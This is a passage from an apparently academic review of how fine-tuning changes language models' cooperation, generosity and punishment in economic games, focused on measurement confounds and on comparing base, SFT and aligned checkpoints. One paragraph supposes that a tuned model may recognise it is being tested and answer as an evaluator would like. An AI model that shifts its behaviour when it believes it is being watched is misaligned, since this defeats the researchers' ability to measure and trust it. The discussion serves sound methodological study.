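Now suppose that fine-tuning teaches the model to follow the question every time but leaves its disposition unchanged. Its rejection rate for unfair offers falls from 38% to 30%, and an experimenter who looked only at that figure would wrongly report that training had made the model less willing to punish. The gap between its rejection rates for unfair and fair offers rises from 18 to 30 percentage points, which would wrongly suggest that training had made the model more sensitive to unfairness.

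Random answers pull every rate in a two-option game towards 50%, so rare choices look more common than they are and common choices look rarer. If the same base model cooperates in 80% of the trials it follows, its observed cooperation rate is 68%. Removing the noise then raises cooperation from 68% to 80% and lowers rejection from 38% to 30%. A model that has only become more reliable can therefore appear more generous and forgiving.

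Random answers shift the result in the opposite direction when the answer is an amount. Suppose a model playing the dictator would deliberately give 10 points out of 100, but names a random number from 0 to 100 in 40% of trials. It would give 26 on average, so answering more reliably would make it look meaner.

Questions with an obvious answer can help estimate the noise. If no model would deliberately reject an even split, a 20% rejection rate for even splits implies that 40% of the answers are random. Dividing the 18-point difference in rejection rates between unfair and even offers by 0.6 then gives a true rejection rate of 30% for unfair offers. This correction assumes that random answers split evenly between accepting and rejecting, and that they are equally common for both kinds of offer. A base model that tends to choose whichever option comes first would violate the first assumption.

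Even when models understand the options, they also differ in how consistently they choose the one they prefer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve tuned models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. They estimated each model's dislike of risk and, separately, how strongly a given advantage shifted its choices. The shift was almost forty times stronger for Gemma 4 31B than for Llama 3.1 8B. By these estimates, when one investment is better by the equivalent of 5 percentage points of return, Llama would choose it about 55% of the time and Gemma more than 99.9% of the time. Both models prefer the same investment, but Llama's choice rate makes it look almost indifferent.

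Training can change this sharpness. When Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of the same Llama model, each towards a chosen attitude to risk, the figure rose from 0.04 to 0.72 in one and 1.00 in the other. They trained for the strength of the model's choices as well as the direction, so ordinary alignment training may not have an effect this large. Even so, a change in choice rates between two checkpoints does not by itself show that the model's preferences changed.

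A better measure for the ultimatum game would be the offer that a model accepts half the time. Greater sharpness wouldn't move that point, and neither would random answers split evenly between accepting and rejecting. But finding it requires testing a range of offers, and many experiments use only one. The point also doesn't exist for a model that accepts every offer, as some of the tuned models in the previous section do.

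The settings researchers use to run a model can also change its results. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a repeated public goods game. Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of each token choice, spread out the first-round contributions and slightly raised their average. Quantisation, which stores a model's internal numbers at lower precision, had no average effect on contributions. In a separate number-guessing game, however, the 3-billion-parameter model's typical guess was about 0.9 at four-bit precision and 44.5 at eight-bit. If researchers ran a base model at one precision and its tuned version at another, they could mistake such a difference for an effect of training.

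### Getting a choice out of both models

Tuned models normally receive prompts in a chat template, which marks the instructions, the user's message and the start of the assistant's reply. Base models have not been trained on this template and work best with text to continue. Teo therefore gave both kinds of model the same rules but ended the prompts differently. The tuned model was told that it was participant P1 and had to decide how many tokens to contribute. The base model was given an unfinished record of the first round, ending "participant P1 places", and supplied the number.

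A model can answer very differently when asked to make its own choice than when asked to predict what a participant did. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, asked GPT-4o for its own choices in several games and for its guesses about other participants. GPT-4o cooperated with a cooperative partner 98% of the time but guessed that only 67% of others would. After a defection, it cooperated 2% of the time but guessed that 33% of others would. Both gaps are 31 points, and both occur within a single tuned model. A comparison that asks the base model to predict a participant's recorded choice and the tuned model to make its own could therefore show a large difference even if training had no effect.

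Researchers can control for format by testing both models in both formats, as Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) did in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. If the gap between base and tuned models appears within each format, format alone cannot explain it.

Researchers can also end the prompt just where the decision belongs and read off the probability that the model assigns to each valid answer as the next token, instead of having it write an answer. If "accept" has a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens, dividing 0.54 by their sum, 0.90, gives an acceptance rate of 60%. This method has no sampling error, needs no program to interpret the reply, and works the same way for base and tuned models.

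The same division also gives 60% when "accept" has a probability of 0.03 and "reject" 0.02. In that case the model would have written something else 95% of the time, and the 60% may reflect little more than how common the two words are in ordinary text. Shapira and colleagues therefore dropped a pair of models from a game unless both models put an average of at least 80% of their probability on valid answers.

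Meeting that threshold depended heavily on the prompt. The original prompt ended with an unfinished line of structured data, in which a field named "decision" had no value yet. With looser endings, the share of probability on valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10% for base models. A base model that appears to answer at random may therefore just need a prompt that shows more clearly where the answer goes. The threshold also has a drawback, because it excludes the base models that are worst at keeping to a format, and those may be the ones that post-training changes most.

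No particular threshold separates meaningful answers from meaningless ones. Buchanan and Foster measured the same share and found 75.8% for the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, just under the 80% cut-off, but that model still ranked the investments with perfect consistency. The share also depends on which tokens the experimenter counts. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has seven tokens for the letter A, ignoring capitalization and spaces, and leaving some out would make the model seem less compliant than it is.

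Token probabilities capture the answer a model would give immediately, whereas many tuned models reason at length before answering. Better prompts cannot fix this limitation. The method therefore compares two checkpoints' immediate answers fairly, but it might not predict how the tuned model behaves in use.

### Unreadable answers

When models write out their answers, researchers usually use a program to extract the choice, and they have to decide what to do when it fails. In one version of Teo's public goods game, players could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others after every round. Each point took one token from the punisher and three from the target. If the program could not find a number in a model's reply, it recorded zero points, so Teo treats the measured punishment as a lower bound.

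This rule records an unreadable answer as zero punishment, so a formatting failure looks like leniency. Suppose that a base model and its tuned version both assign four punishment points on average. If the program can read 90% of the base model's answers but only 60% of the tuned model's, perhaps because the tuned model surrounds its numbers with commentary, the recorded averages are 3.6 and 2.4. Training then appears to have cut punishment by a third. If the base model has more unreadable answers, the same rule could hide a real decline.

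Teo argues that the false zeros have little effect on relative measures, such as whether high contributors receive more punishment than low contributors. But if the program fails at random in 30% of cases, the difference between the two groups shrinks by 30%. Its direction stays the same, but comparing its size in base and tuned models would be misleading.

Leaving out the unreadable answers is usually better when there are few of them. Lu and colleagues excluded 3.2% of GPT-4o's replies for breaking the required format, which could shift an overall rate by only about 3 points even if all the missing answers would have gone the same way. If 40% were missing, the readable answers might be quite unrepresentative. An experimenter can show how much this matters by calculating the result twice, once counting every missing answer as punishment and once counting none as punishment. Outright refusals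 are worth counting separately, because a refusal to answer a question about punishing someone may reflect the reluctance the experiment is meant to measure.

### Order, labels and menus

A tendency to choose the first option may explain some of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers in Li and Shirado's games. Buchanan and Foster developed six diagnostics that can help identify this kind of problem. Each compares a model's choices with those of a perfectly consistent chooser, who would score 1.

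| Diagnostic | What a consistent chooser does | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the options offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Shows no preference between two labels for the same investment | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favours an investment with a higher return and a lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Favours X over Z after favouring X over Y and Y over Z | 0.857 to 1.000 |
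| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse investment gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two investments when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models' choices reflected what made an investment good, but they also depended on things that should not have mattered. Even the best reflexivity score, 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to a split of roughly 58–42 between two labels for the same investment. GPT-4o scored 0.009, meaning it chose one label more than 99% of the time. Six of the seven open-weight models leaned towards the first option. A model with a perfect monotonicity score could still choose the worse option 45% of the time, because it passes if it gives the better option even a slightly higher probability.

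The order of the options matters most when a model is close to indifferent between them. Buchanan and Foster point out that this position bias does no harm when the options are identical investments, since either label leads to the same result. It could do a lot of harm in a punishment game, where the decision to pay for punishment may be close and the order could then determine whether the model looks vindictive or forgiving.

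As a control, they presented each choice twice with the labels swapped, then combined the two answers using log-odds. The log-odds of A over B are the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's, so they are zero when the two are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A are 2 when A means "punish" and 1 when A means "do not punish". The model's bias toward the label A adds the same amount to both figures, while its preference for punishing raises the first and lowers the second. Half the difference, 0.5, is therefore the preference for punishing, equivalent to a rate of about 62%. The first version alone would have given a rate of 88%, and the second alone 27%.

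Averaging the two raw rates is simpler and gives about 58% here, but it works badly when the bias is strong. A model that always picks A punishes in exactly half of the trials across the two label orders, whether its partner was kind or unkind. Its reciprocity therefore appears to be zero, and its answers look random in the combined data though they are completely predictable. Reporting the two orders separately would reveal the bias.

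Position bias can change during training, so a fair comparison must correct for it in both checkpoints. In an early version of Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's reflexivity score rose from 0.836 to 0.997 when they trained it towards one attitude to risk and fell to 0.606 when they trained it towards another. But all twelve models in their main experiment were tuned, and the task was choosing investments, so the results don't establish whether base models are more or less biased than tuned ones in games.

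Because the models scored poorly on independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding an option such as "send a warning" to a punishment game may change how often they punish rather than do nothing, even if they never send a warning. A fair comparison therefore requires giving both checkpoints the same options.

### A change of prompt that reverses the result

An appendix to Lu and colleagues' paper contains the clearest warning about prompt wording. GPT-4o played a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player learns the first player's choice before responding. In one set of payoffs, two cooperators earn 45 points each, two defectors earn 15 each, and a lone defector earns 90 while the cooperator earns 10. Defecting against a defector therefore earns the second player 5 points more than cooperating, so the game tests withdrawal of cooperation rather than costly punishment.

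Lu and colleagues first wrote a prompt suited to a language model, then repeated the experiment with the instructions that 112 people had read in an earlier study. They also tried telling GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, or to consider whether its action would turn out well if the other participant did the same. The table shows average results over six sets of payoffs in each game.

| Choice as second player | Original human instructions | Refined prompt | Told to be self-interested | Told to consider everyone acting alike | People |
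|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after cooperation | 95% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 31% |
| Cooperated after defection | 95% | 2% | 34% | 0% | 6% |
| Returned points in the trust game | 97% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 33% |
| Accepted an unequal ultimatum offer | 92% | 92% | 95% | 52% | 91% |

With the original instructions, GPT-4o cooperated with defectors as often as with cooperators. With the refined prompt, it almost never cooperated with defectors, and in the payoff set described above the rate fell from 100% to 2%. Its other choices barely changed. Depending on the prompt, a researcher would have called GPT-4o either unconditionally forgiving or strictly reciprocal. Lu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as qualitatively similar, which is fair except for cooperation after defection.

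The cause of the reversal is uncertain. The refined prompt is much shorter and advises the model to maximise its points. That advice cannot fully explain the reversal, because a player who followed it would also defect against a cooperator, earning 90 points instead of 45, and GPT-4o almost never did. The question after the instructions included a sample answer in which the player cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector, the same pattern GPT-4o produced. But Lu and colleagues describe replacing only the general instructions, so the sample answer probably appeared in both versions and could not have caused the reversal by itself.

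GPT-4o's 2% rate of cooperating with a defector isn't a stable measure of its tendencies either. The rate was 34% when the model was told to be purely self-interested, which should have made it even less willing to cooperate. Costly punishment also depended on the wording in one case. GPT-4o accepted an offer of 80 points for the proposer and 20 for the responder 96% of the time under the refined prompt, but only 4% of the time when told to consider everyone acting alike.

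Rewriting the prompt changed one of GPT-4o's rates by 93 points with no change in its training, so a claim that tuned models are reluctant to retaliate needs support from several reasonable prompts. A conclusion that holds for only one prompt may result from that prompt rather than from training. This matters even more when the comparison includes a base model, which often needs its own prompt.

### Imaginary money and familiar games

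The models in these experiments play for imaginary money. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that each point was worth $0.50, $50 or $5,000 and found that the amount had little effect. Cooperation after defection stayed between 2% and 8%, and acceptance of unequal ultimatum offers stayed between 92% and 96%. Because no real money was at stake, this result doesn't show how GPT-4o would act if its choices had consequences. Polachek and colleagues' experiment showed that the result also doesn't hold for every model.

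Imaginary stakes may affect a base model and its tuned version differently. A base model continuing the record of an experiment could reproduce the choices of people who were playing for real money, while a tuned model answering as an assistant may choose as if the money didn't matter. Asking both models to choose on behalf of a person with something to lose would reduce this difference.

Familiar games pose another problem. Standard games make it easy to compare models with people, and researchers rely on them heavily. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 of them. But Shapira and colleagues note that one-shot games of this type are abundant in the text that models learn from. A model could recall the textbook solution, or the usual result with human participants, without weighing the payoffs it is given.

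Some results look like recall. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated with a cooperator 15% of the time under the least favourable payoffs and 50% under some of the most favourable, while GPT-4o's rate stayed between 90% and 100%. Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have followed a fixed rule of cooperating when possible. Teo found that the largest Qwen model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but usually kept contributing at its normal level even when the prompt announced the final round. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response suited to the type of game rather than work one out from the details.

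Neither result is conclusive, because GPT-4o's cooperation was already so high that better payoffs could hardly raise it, and the Qwen model may have been unable to reason backwards from the last round. According to Teo, the more capable models in Affonso's experiment did defect at the end of a finite game. Even that is ambiguous, because final-round defection is a textbook result.

A stronger test would change the rules so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. For example, in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, a player loses every point it gives its partner. If each point given returned 1.5 points to the giver, even a selfish player would give. A model that still kept its points would probably be responding to the familiar version of the game. Running this test on the base and tuned models would indicate whether fine-tuning had changed the model's preferences or its dependence on remembered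 examples.

A model that has never seen a particular game may also infer that a researcher is examining its behaviour, and then choose what an evaluator would like to see. Lu and colleagues' refined prompt makes the test obvious by opening with "Welcome to the Experiment". Because preference training rewards answers that judges approve of, this effect could be stronger in tuned models, and it could both raise giving and lower punishment. Researchers could test whether the asymmetry depends on an obvious experiment by setting the same payoffs in an ordinary task, such as dividing a fee between contractors.

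### Controls for judging the evidence

Few experiments include every control. A missing one matters most when the error it allows would push the results in the direction that the researchers report. The most useful controls for a comparison of base and tuned models are these:

- Both models come from one lineage and run at the same temperature and numerical precision.
- Each model plays in both formats, as text to continue and in a chat template.
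- The researchers report how often each model gives a valid answer, and they never count an unreadable answer or a refusal as zero punishment.
- Each choice appears in both orders, with the same menu for both models.
- The result holds under several wordings of the prompt.
- Easy questions and a range of offers separate random answering from a change in preference, and a neutral partner separates reciprocity from general generosity or harshness.
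- Altered payoffs or an unfamiliar story produce the same difference between the models.

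## Does fine-tuning make models more generous?

Two experiments from 2026 compared base models with tuned models from the same lineages. On average, tuned models contributed more than base models in Teo's ten-round public goods game but cooperated less in a larger set of 200-round games. Much of the difference between the results comes from three base models that cooperate almost every time, whatever the payoffs.

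### Qwen models over ten rounds

Teo ran the public goods game with Qwen 2.5 in 360 settings, covering every combination of six model sizes, five temperatures, two numerical precisions, three task framings, and base or instruction-tuned versions. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token placed in the shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. A player who contributed a token therefore lost 0.6 tokens, while the other three gained 1.2 between them.

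Teo then estimated how much each setting shifted contributions with the others held fixed. The coefficient for using a base model instead of a tuned one was −0.120 for the first round and −0.080 for the average of rounds six to ten. Because Teo standardised the predictors, and base and tuned models were equally represented, these coefficients equal half the gap between the two types. By this estimate, tuned models contributed about 24% of the endowment (4.8 tokens) more than base models in the first round and about 16% (3.2 tokens) more in rounds six to ten. No other setting affected the first-round contribution nearly as much, and model size had no detectable effect on it.

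The gap narrowed because the base models' contributions rose faster than the tuned models', which also rose. Average contributions at each model size rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, while people in the comparison experiment cut theirs by 0.91. Teo's finding that tuned models settle at a higher level therefore comes from games in which cooperation rarely came under pressure.

Teo suggests that instruction tuning brings out a cooperative tendency that leads the model to contribute. The difference in prompt format described earlier could also explain the result, because the base models predicted a participant's contribution while the tuned models chose their own.

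Random answers from the base models are a less likely explanation. A model that picked numbers from 0 to 20 at random would vary its contributions much more than one that usually gives a similar amount, but Teo found that first-round contributions were about equally spread in base and tuned models. The base models seem to have had their own typical amounts, which were lower. Teo had no intermediate checkpoint, so even a real increase could have come from supervised fine-tuning, preference training or any other difference between the two versions.

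### Three checkpoints in seven lineages

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three checkpoints from each of seven open model lineages with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a later version they call Aligned. Four of the Aligned checkpoints were trained with DPO and two with RLHF. The seventh, from the DeepSeekMath lineage, was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, which counts here as reasoning training rather than alignment training.

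Liu and colleagues had copies of a single checkpoint play one another for 200 rounds. They told the models that there was a 99% chance of another round and that they should maximise their points over the long run. The models could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. Every checkpoint had to write a rationale and then choose one of the permitted, labelled actions. This avoids the main confound in Teo's comparison, although the response format suits a tuned model better than a base model.

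Six of the seven games offer two choices, one of which counts as cooperation. In the donation game, for example, each of three players can give up points to benefit the other two. At the most favourable setting, giving up 1 point gives each of the others 1.2 points. If all three give, each gains a net 1.4 points, but a player always earns more in that round by keeping the point, whatever the others do.

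In the seventh game, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount from a range. If the amounts differ, both payments are based on the lower one, with a bonus for the player who named it and a penalty for the other. The pair does best when both name the maximum, but each can gain by naming a slightly lower amount.

The table shows results averaged over the seven lineages, with forty rounds visible. In each cell, the left number is for the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and the right number is for the least favourable. The figures are percentages, except in the traveller's dilemma, where 0 is the lowest permitted claim and 100 is the highest.

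| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to a shared pool | 60 → 57 | 43 → 34 | 42 → 31 |
| Common-pool resource | Take less from a shared resource | 68 → 66 | 31 → 27 | 24 → 20 |
| Donation | Pay to give points to the others | 54 → 54 | 16 → 13 | 12 → 9 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for a benefit that everyone receives | 81 → 70 | 52 → 42 | 46 → 34 |
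| Assurance | Join a project that needs enough members | 87 → 87 | 81 → 75 | 85 → 76 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Make a high claim | 40 → 38 | 67 → 67 | 63 → 60 |

The base models cooperate more than the tuned models in each of the five two-choice games in the table, and Liu and colleagues report the same ordering for the trust game. The gap is widest in the donation game, where cooperation at the favourable end falls from 54% in base models to 16% after SFT and 12% at the Aligned checkpoint. In the traveller's dilemma, however, the tuned models make higher claims, which are more cooperative.

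### Are the base models choosing at random?

A donation rate of 54% that does not change with the payoffs looks like random choice. If the models were choosing at random, the fall to 16% might only mean that fine-tuning taught them to choose deliberately.

Liu and colleagues' appendices give results for individual lineages, which rule out the simplest form of this objection. The table below averages each lineage's results over the four payoff settings, again with forty rounds visible.

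| Lineage | Public goods: base | SFT | Aligned | Donation: base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | 98% | 38% | 30% | 89% | 14% | 6% |
| Mistral / Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% | 48% | 27% | 15% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% | 42% | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen3 / Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 53% | 41% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
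| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 1% |

Among the base models, only Mistral and InternLM2 donate at rates anywhere near 50%. The average combines three models that almost always donate with two that almost never do.

The three base models that almost always cooperate may not be generous. SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative action at least 99% of the time in all five symmetric two-choice games, at every payoff setting, yet its average claim in the traveller's dilemma was only about 4 on a scale from 0 to 100. A generous or far-sighted player would have little reason to combine those choices, but they could result from a model nearly always picking the first option on a list.

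An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), makes this explanation plausible. Its public goods game labelled the cooperative action zero, while its traveller's dilemma gave the highest claim the highest label. If the later experiment used the same order, always choosing the first label would produce both of SmolLM2's results. The base versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeekMath also made fairly low claims, around 27 and 32, so a weaker form of the same bias may have affected them.

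The direction of the public goods average depends on these three models. Without them, the mean contribution rate rises from 28% in the base models to 38% after SFT and 47% at the Aligned checkpoint. Each of the four remaining lineages ends with a higher rate than it started with, although much of the rise in the mean comes from Zephyr, and OLMo's rate rises by only about 3 points. The direction matches Teo's result in the same type of game. One of the four lineages, Nemotron-Cascade, also starts from a Qwen base model, but from a later generation than Teo's.

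The donation results depend less on the same three models. Without them, the average still falls from 23% to 16% and then 13%, although two of the four remaining base models hardly donate. In the common-pool resource game, the Aligned checkpoint cooperates less than its base model in all seven lineages. Saturated base models therefore explain the reversal in one game but not every decline.

Some base models clearly respond to the payoffs. As the cost of volunteering rises from an eighth to seven-eighths of the benefit, the cooperation rate of OLMo's base model drops from 83% to 30%, while that of its Aligned checkpoint drops only from 45% to 30%. Fine-tuning therefore made the model less responsive to cost in that lineage and game. InternLM2's base model, by contrast, may well be answering at random, since its average cooperation rates stay between 35% and 46% in all five symmetric games,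 including the assurance game, in which joining is the best choice if the others join.

Liu and colleagues answer the objection by noting that two of the base models respond to history. When the visible record grows from two rounds to forty, cooperation falls by 7.6 percentage points in InternLM2's base model and by 6.0 in Nemotron-Cascade's. A model that ignored the prompt would not change in this way. But this evidence comes from only two of seven lineages, and a longer record also lengthens the prompt, which could itself disrupt a small base model's choices.

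### The memory curse

Models often cooperate less when they can see more of the previous rounds. *The Memory Curse*, which named this pattern, tested seven tuned models in four games lasting up to 500 rounds. A longer visible history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see eighty. Llama-3.3-70B was among the models unaffected in that game, but its cooperation in the trust game fell from 51% to 7%.

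The content of the history matters more than its length. In one test, the researchers kept eighty rounds of history visible but replaced all except the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, then fell again as the researchers restored more of the real record.

In the later experiment, Liu and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning strengthens this pattern. Averaged over the six two-choice games, moving from two visible rounds to forty reduced cooperation by these amounts:

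| Checkpoint | Average fall in percentage points | Lineages in which cooperation fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.2 | 2 of 7 |
| SFT | 8.1 | 7 of 7 |
| Aligned | 10.9 | 7 of 7 |

Of the 9.8-point difference between the base and Aligned checkpoints, 6.9 points are already present after SFT. The further 2.8 points are small compared with the differences between lineages, and their confidence interval includes zero. If fine-tuning makes models more sensitive to a long history, more of the effect appears to come from example answers than from preference training.

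The three base models that almost always cooperate complicate this result too. Because each model plays copies of itself, their records contain very little except cooperation, and seeing more of it gives them no reason to stop. Their near-zero changes are therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a history of defection. Among the other four lineages, cooperation falls by an average of about 2.7 points at the base stage, 7.3 after SFT and 9.0 at the Aligned checkpoint. The pattern remains but is weaker, and InternLM2 is an exception, since its tuned checkpoints lose less cooperation than its base model.

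Longer memory also explains only part of the overall difference in cooperation. With forty rounds visible, SFT checkpoints cooperate about 27 points less than base models, and Aligned checkpoints about 30 points less, averaged over the five symmetric two-choice games. The longer history accounts for 7 to 10 points of these gaps, so roughly 20 points would remain with only two rounds visible.

Liu and colleagues suggest feedback between players as a possible mechanism. A model that stops cooperating after a defection can prompt its partner to do the same, and the partner's response then becomes part of the record for the next round. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two copies of a model play each other, and each cooperates 98% of the time after mutual cooperation. After any defection, each returns to cooperation with a fixed probability. Over a long game, they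 cooperate in about 91% of decisions if that probability is 50%, but in only about 28% if it is 10%.

If the two versions opened in the same way, they would differ only in how readily they forgive, since they respond identically to mutual cooperation. A low average cooperation rate over 200 rounds can therefore come from stronger withdrawal, a form of negative reciprocity, without any loss of initial generosity. It can also come from a model that was ungenerous from the start, and the average alone can't distinguish the two.

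### One-shot choices and the last stage of training

Liu and colleagues also asked each checkpoint for a single decision, with no history and no mention of future rounds. These results come closer to measuring initial generosity, although outside the donation game they also depend on the model's predictions of what other players will do. The main comparison, between the SFT and Aligned checkpoints, isolates the effect of whatever training came after SFT.

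| Game | Aligned minus SFT, one decision | Aligned minus SFT, 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Common-pool resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Trust, all roles together | −3.9 | +0.2 |

The public goods game is the only one with a one-shot difference that is large compared with the variation between lineages. The later training raised one-shot contributions in that game by nearly 9 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared over repeated play. In the volunteer's dilemma, the Aligned checkpoint compared less favorably in repeated play than in a single decision in all seven lineages. A one-shot test could therefore suggest that preference training makes a model more cooperative when it has no such effect over a long interaction.

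Of these games, the donation game comes closest to testing unconditional generosity. A player who donates gives up the same amount and helps the others by the same amount whatever the others choose, much as in a dictator game with two recipients. The later training lowered one-shot donations by only 1.7 points on average, raising them in some lineages and lowering them in others. This is weak evidence against the idea that preference training makes models generally more willing to give.

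In another test, Liu and colleagues gave the SFT and Aligned checkpoints identical records from earlier public goods games, which removes the feedback between players. When the prompt said the game would probably continue, the SFT checkpoints contributed about 58% of the time with the records hidden and 42% with them shown. The Aligned checkpoints contributed about 63% and 41% of the time. Their slightly higher contributions without the records and larger drop with them fit the difference between one-shot and repeated play.

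When the prompt said that this was the final round, seeing the records still reduced contributions, by 16 points for SFT and 12 for Aligned. A player cannot influence anyone's future behaviour in a final round, so encouraging later cooperation cannot be the only reason the models gave less. They may have been retaliating, copying what the others had done, or following a rule they had learned for repeated games. The base models were not included in this test.

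Recent commercial and open models may not be generous even at the start of a game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled. The experiments did not include base models for comparison, but they make it harder to treat opening generosity as a standard result of alignment training.

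### Seven stages in one lineage

Nemotron-Cascade is the only lineage for which Liu and colleagues report one-shot results that include the base model. They tested seven checkpoints of this lineage, which went through four more rounds of reinforcement learning after RLHF. The table gives average cooperation in the five symmetric two-choice games.

| Checkpoint | One decision | Repeated, two rounds visible | Repeated, forty rounds visible |
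|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 54% | 46% |
| SFT | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| RLHF | 56% | 58% | 39% |
| Instruction following | 67% | 64% | 53% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 65% | 54% |
| Programming | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Software engineering | 62% | 62% | 52% |

SFT lowered one-shot cooperation by about 15 points, and RLHF returned it to its original level. A researcher who compared only the SFT and RLHF checkpoints would conclude that RLHF had made the model much more cooperative, but comparing the base and RLHF checkpoints would show no change. With forty rounds visible, RLHF instead reduced cooperation from 45% to 39%.

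The largest later increase came from a stage that rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers, such as their form, although this has no obvious connection with generosity. The stage raised cooperation by 11 points in single decisions and by almost 15 points with forty rounds visible. It also made the model less sensitive to incentives when forty rounds were visible. Cooperation fell by about 13 points across the tested range of payoffs before this stage, and by less than 1 point afterwards.

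The final checkpoint is more cooperative than the base model in all three columns. When Liu and colleagues include the trust game, however, both models cooperate 54% of the time with forty visible rounds. Whether post-training made this lineage more cooperative therefore depends on which checkpoint a researcher picks and whether they include the trust game.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The public goods game provides the fairest comparison because both experiments used it. In Teo's version, each player receives 0.4 tokens for every token contributed, which is also the least favourable return that Liu and colleagues tested. At that setting, with forty visible rounds, Nemotron-Cascade's contribution rate is 13% in the base model, 46% after SFT and 29% after RLHF. Both fine-tuned stages contribute more than the base model, as Teo also found, even though the prompt has the same form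 at every stage. Prompt format alone is therefore unlikely to explain every such increase.

Liu and colleagues found that lineage explains about 91% of the variation in the gap between SFT and base models in the public goods game, and payoffs explain the rest. An experiment on Qwen alone could have shown a rise and one on Llama 3.1 alone a fall, each with small statistical errors. Teo's 360 settings establish the result for Qwen 2.5 more firmly but cannot show how common it is among lineages.

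Reasoning before the choice may also contribute. Teo's prompt told the tuned models to respond with only an amount, whereas Liu and colleagues required a rationale. In *The Memory Curse*, some models contributed much more when the rationale was removed. Players in its public goods game earned 1.0 if nobody contributed and 1.5 if everybody did. With no history visible, Llama-3.3-70B earned 1.50 when it answered directly and 1.01 when it reasoned first. Llama-4-Scout changed similarly, but Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-120B contributed almost nothing in either condition.

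*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. The tuned version of Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round when prompted for only an action, and almost never when prompted to reason step by step. If fine-tuning mainly raises a model's immediate tendency to cooperate, Teo's prompt would show the increase, but a prompt that requires reasoning could hide it. This remains a hypothesis because neither experiment tested base and tuned models both with and without a rationale.

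Wording can have an equally large effect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the larger models cooperated steadily when the actions were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", but not when they had neutral labels. They tested only tuned models, so it is unclear whether base models would react to the same words.

The remaining difference is game length. Teo's games lasted ten rounds, and contributions usually stayed level or rose. Over 200 rounds, an occasional defection has much more time to start a lasting breakdown. The same lineage could show both Teo's higher opening contributions and the faster loss of cooperation in tuned models. Nemotron-Cascade comes close to this pattern after RLHF, cooperating slightly more than its base model when two rounds are visible and clearly less when forty are.

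### Training can push cooperation in either direction

The effect of fine-tuning on cooperation depends on what the training examples contain. The clearest demonstration comes from *The Memory Curse*, which further trained Mistral-7B on written reasoning from the public goods game. It selected passages that considered long-term consequences, without selecting directly for the final choice. The results below are for eighty visible rounds.

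| Game | Mistral-7B before | After training on forward-looking reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Public goods | 50% | 100% |
| Trust | 35% | 100% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 17% | 96% |

The examples came only from the public goods game, yet cooperation rose in all four games. Cooperating in the traveller's dilemma required choosing a different label, so the model had not simply learned to repeat one answer. But 98% of the selected passages ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned a general habit of cooperating along with, or instead of, a habit of looking ahead. Because all the players were copies of the same model, the results also don't show whether it would keep cooperating with a partner who defected. Testing that would distinguish unconditional generosity from reciprocity.

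Trends across released models are consistent with this flexibility. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that average cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations of OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's. These comparisons cannot show whether post-training caused the changes, because the generations also differ in size and pretraining. But both companies use extensive post-training, so anyone who claims that it generally makes models more cooperative has to explain why the two companies' models moved in opposite directions.

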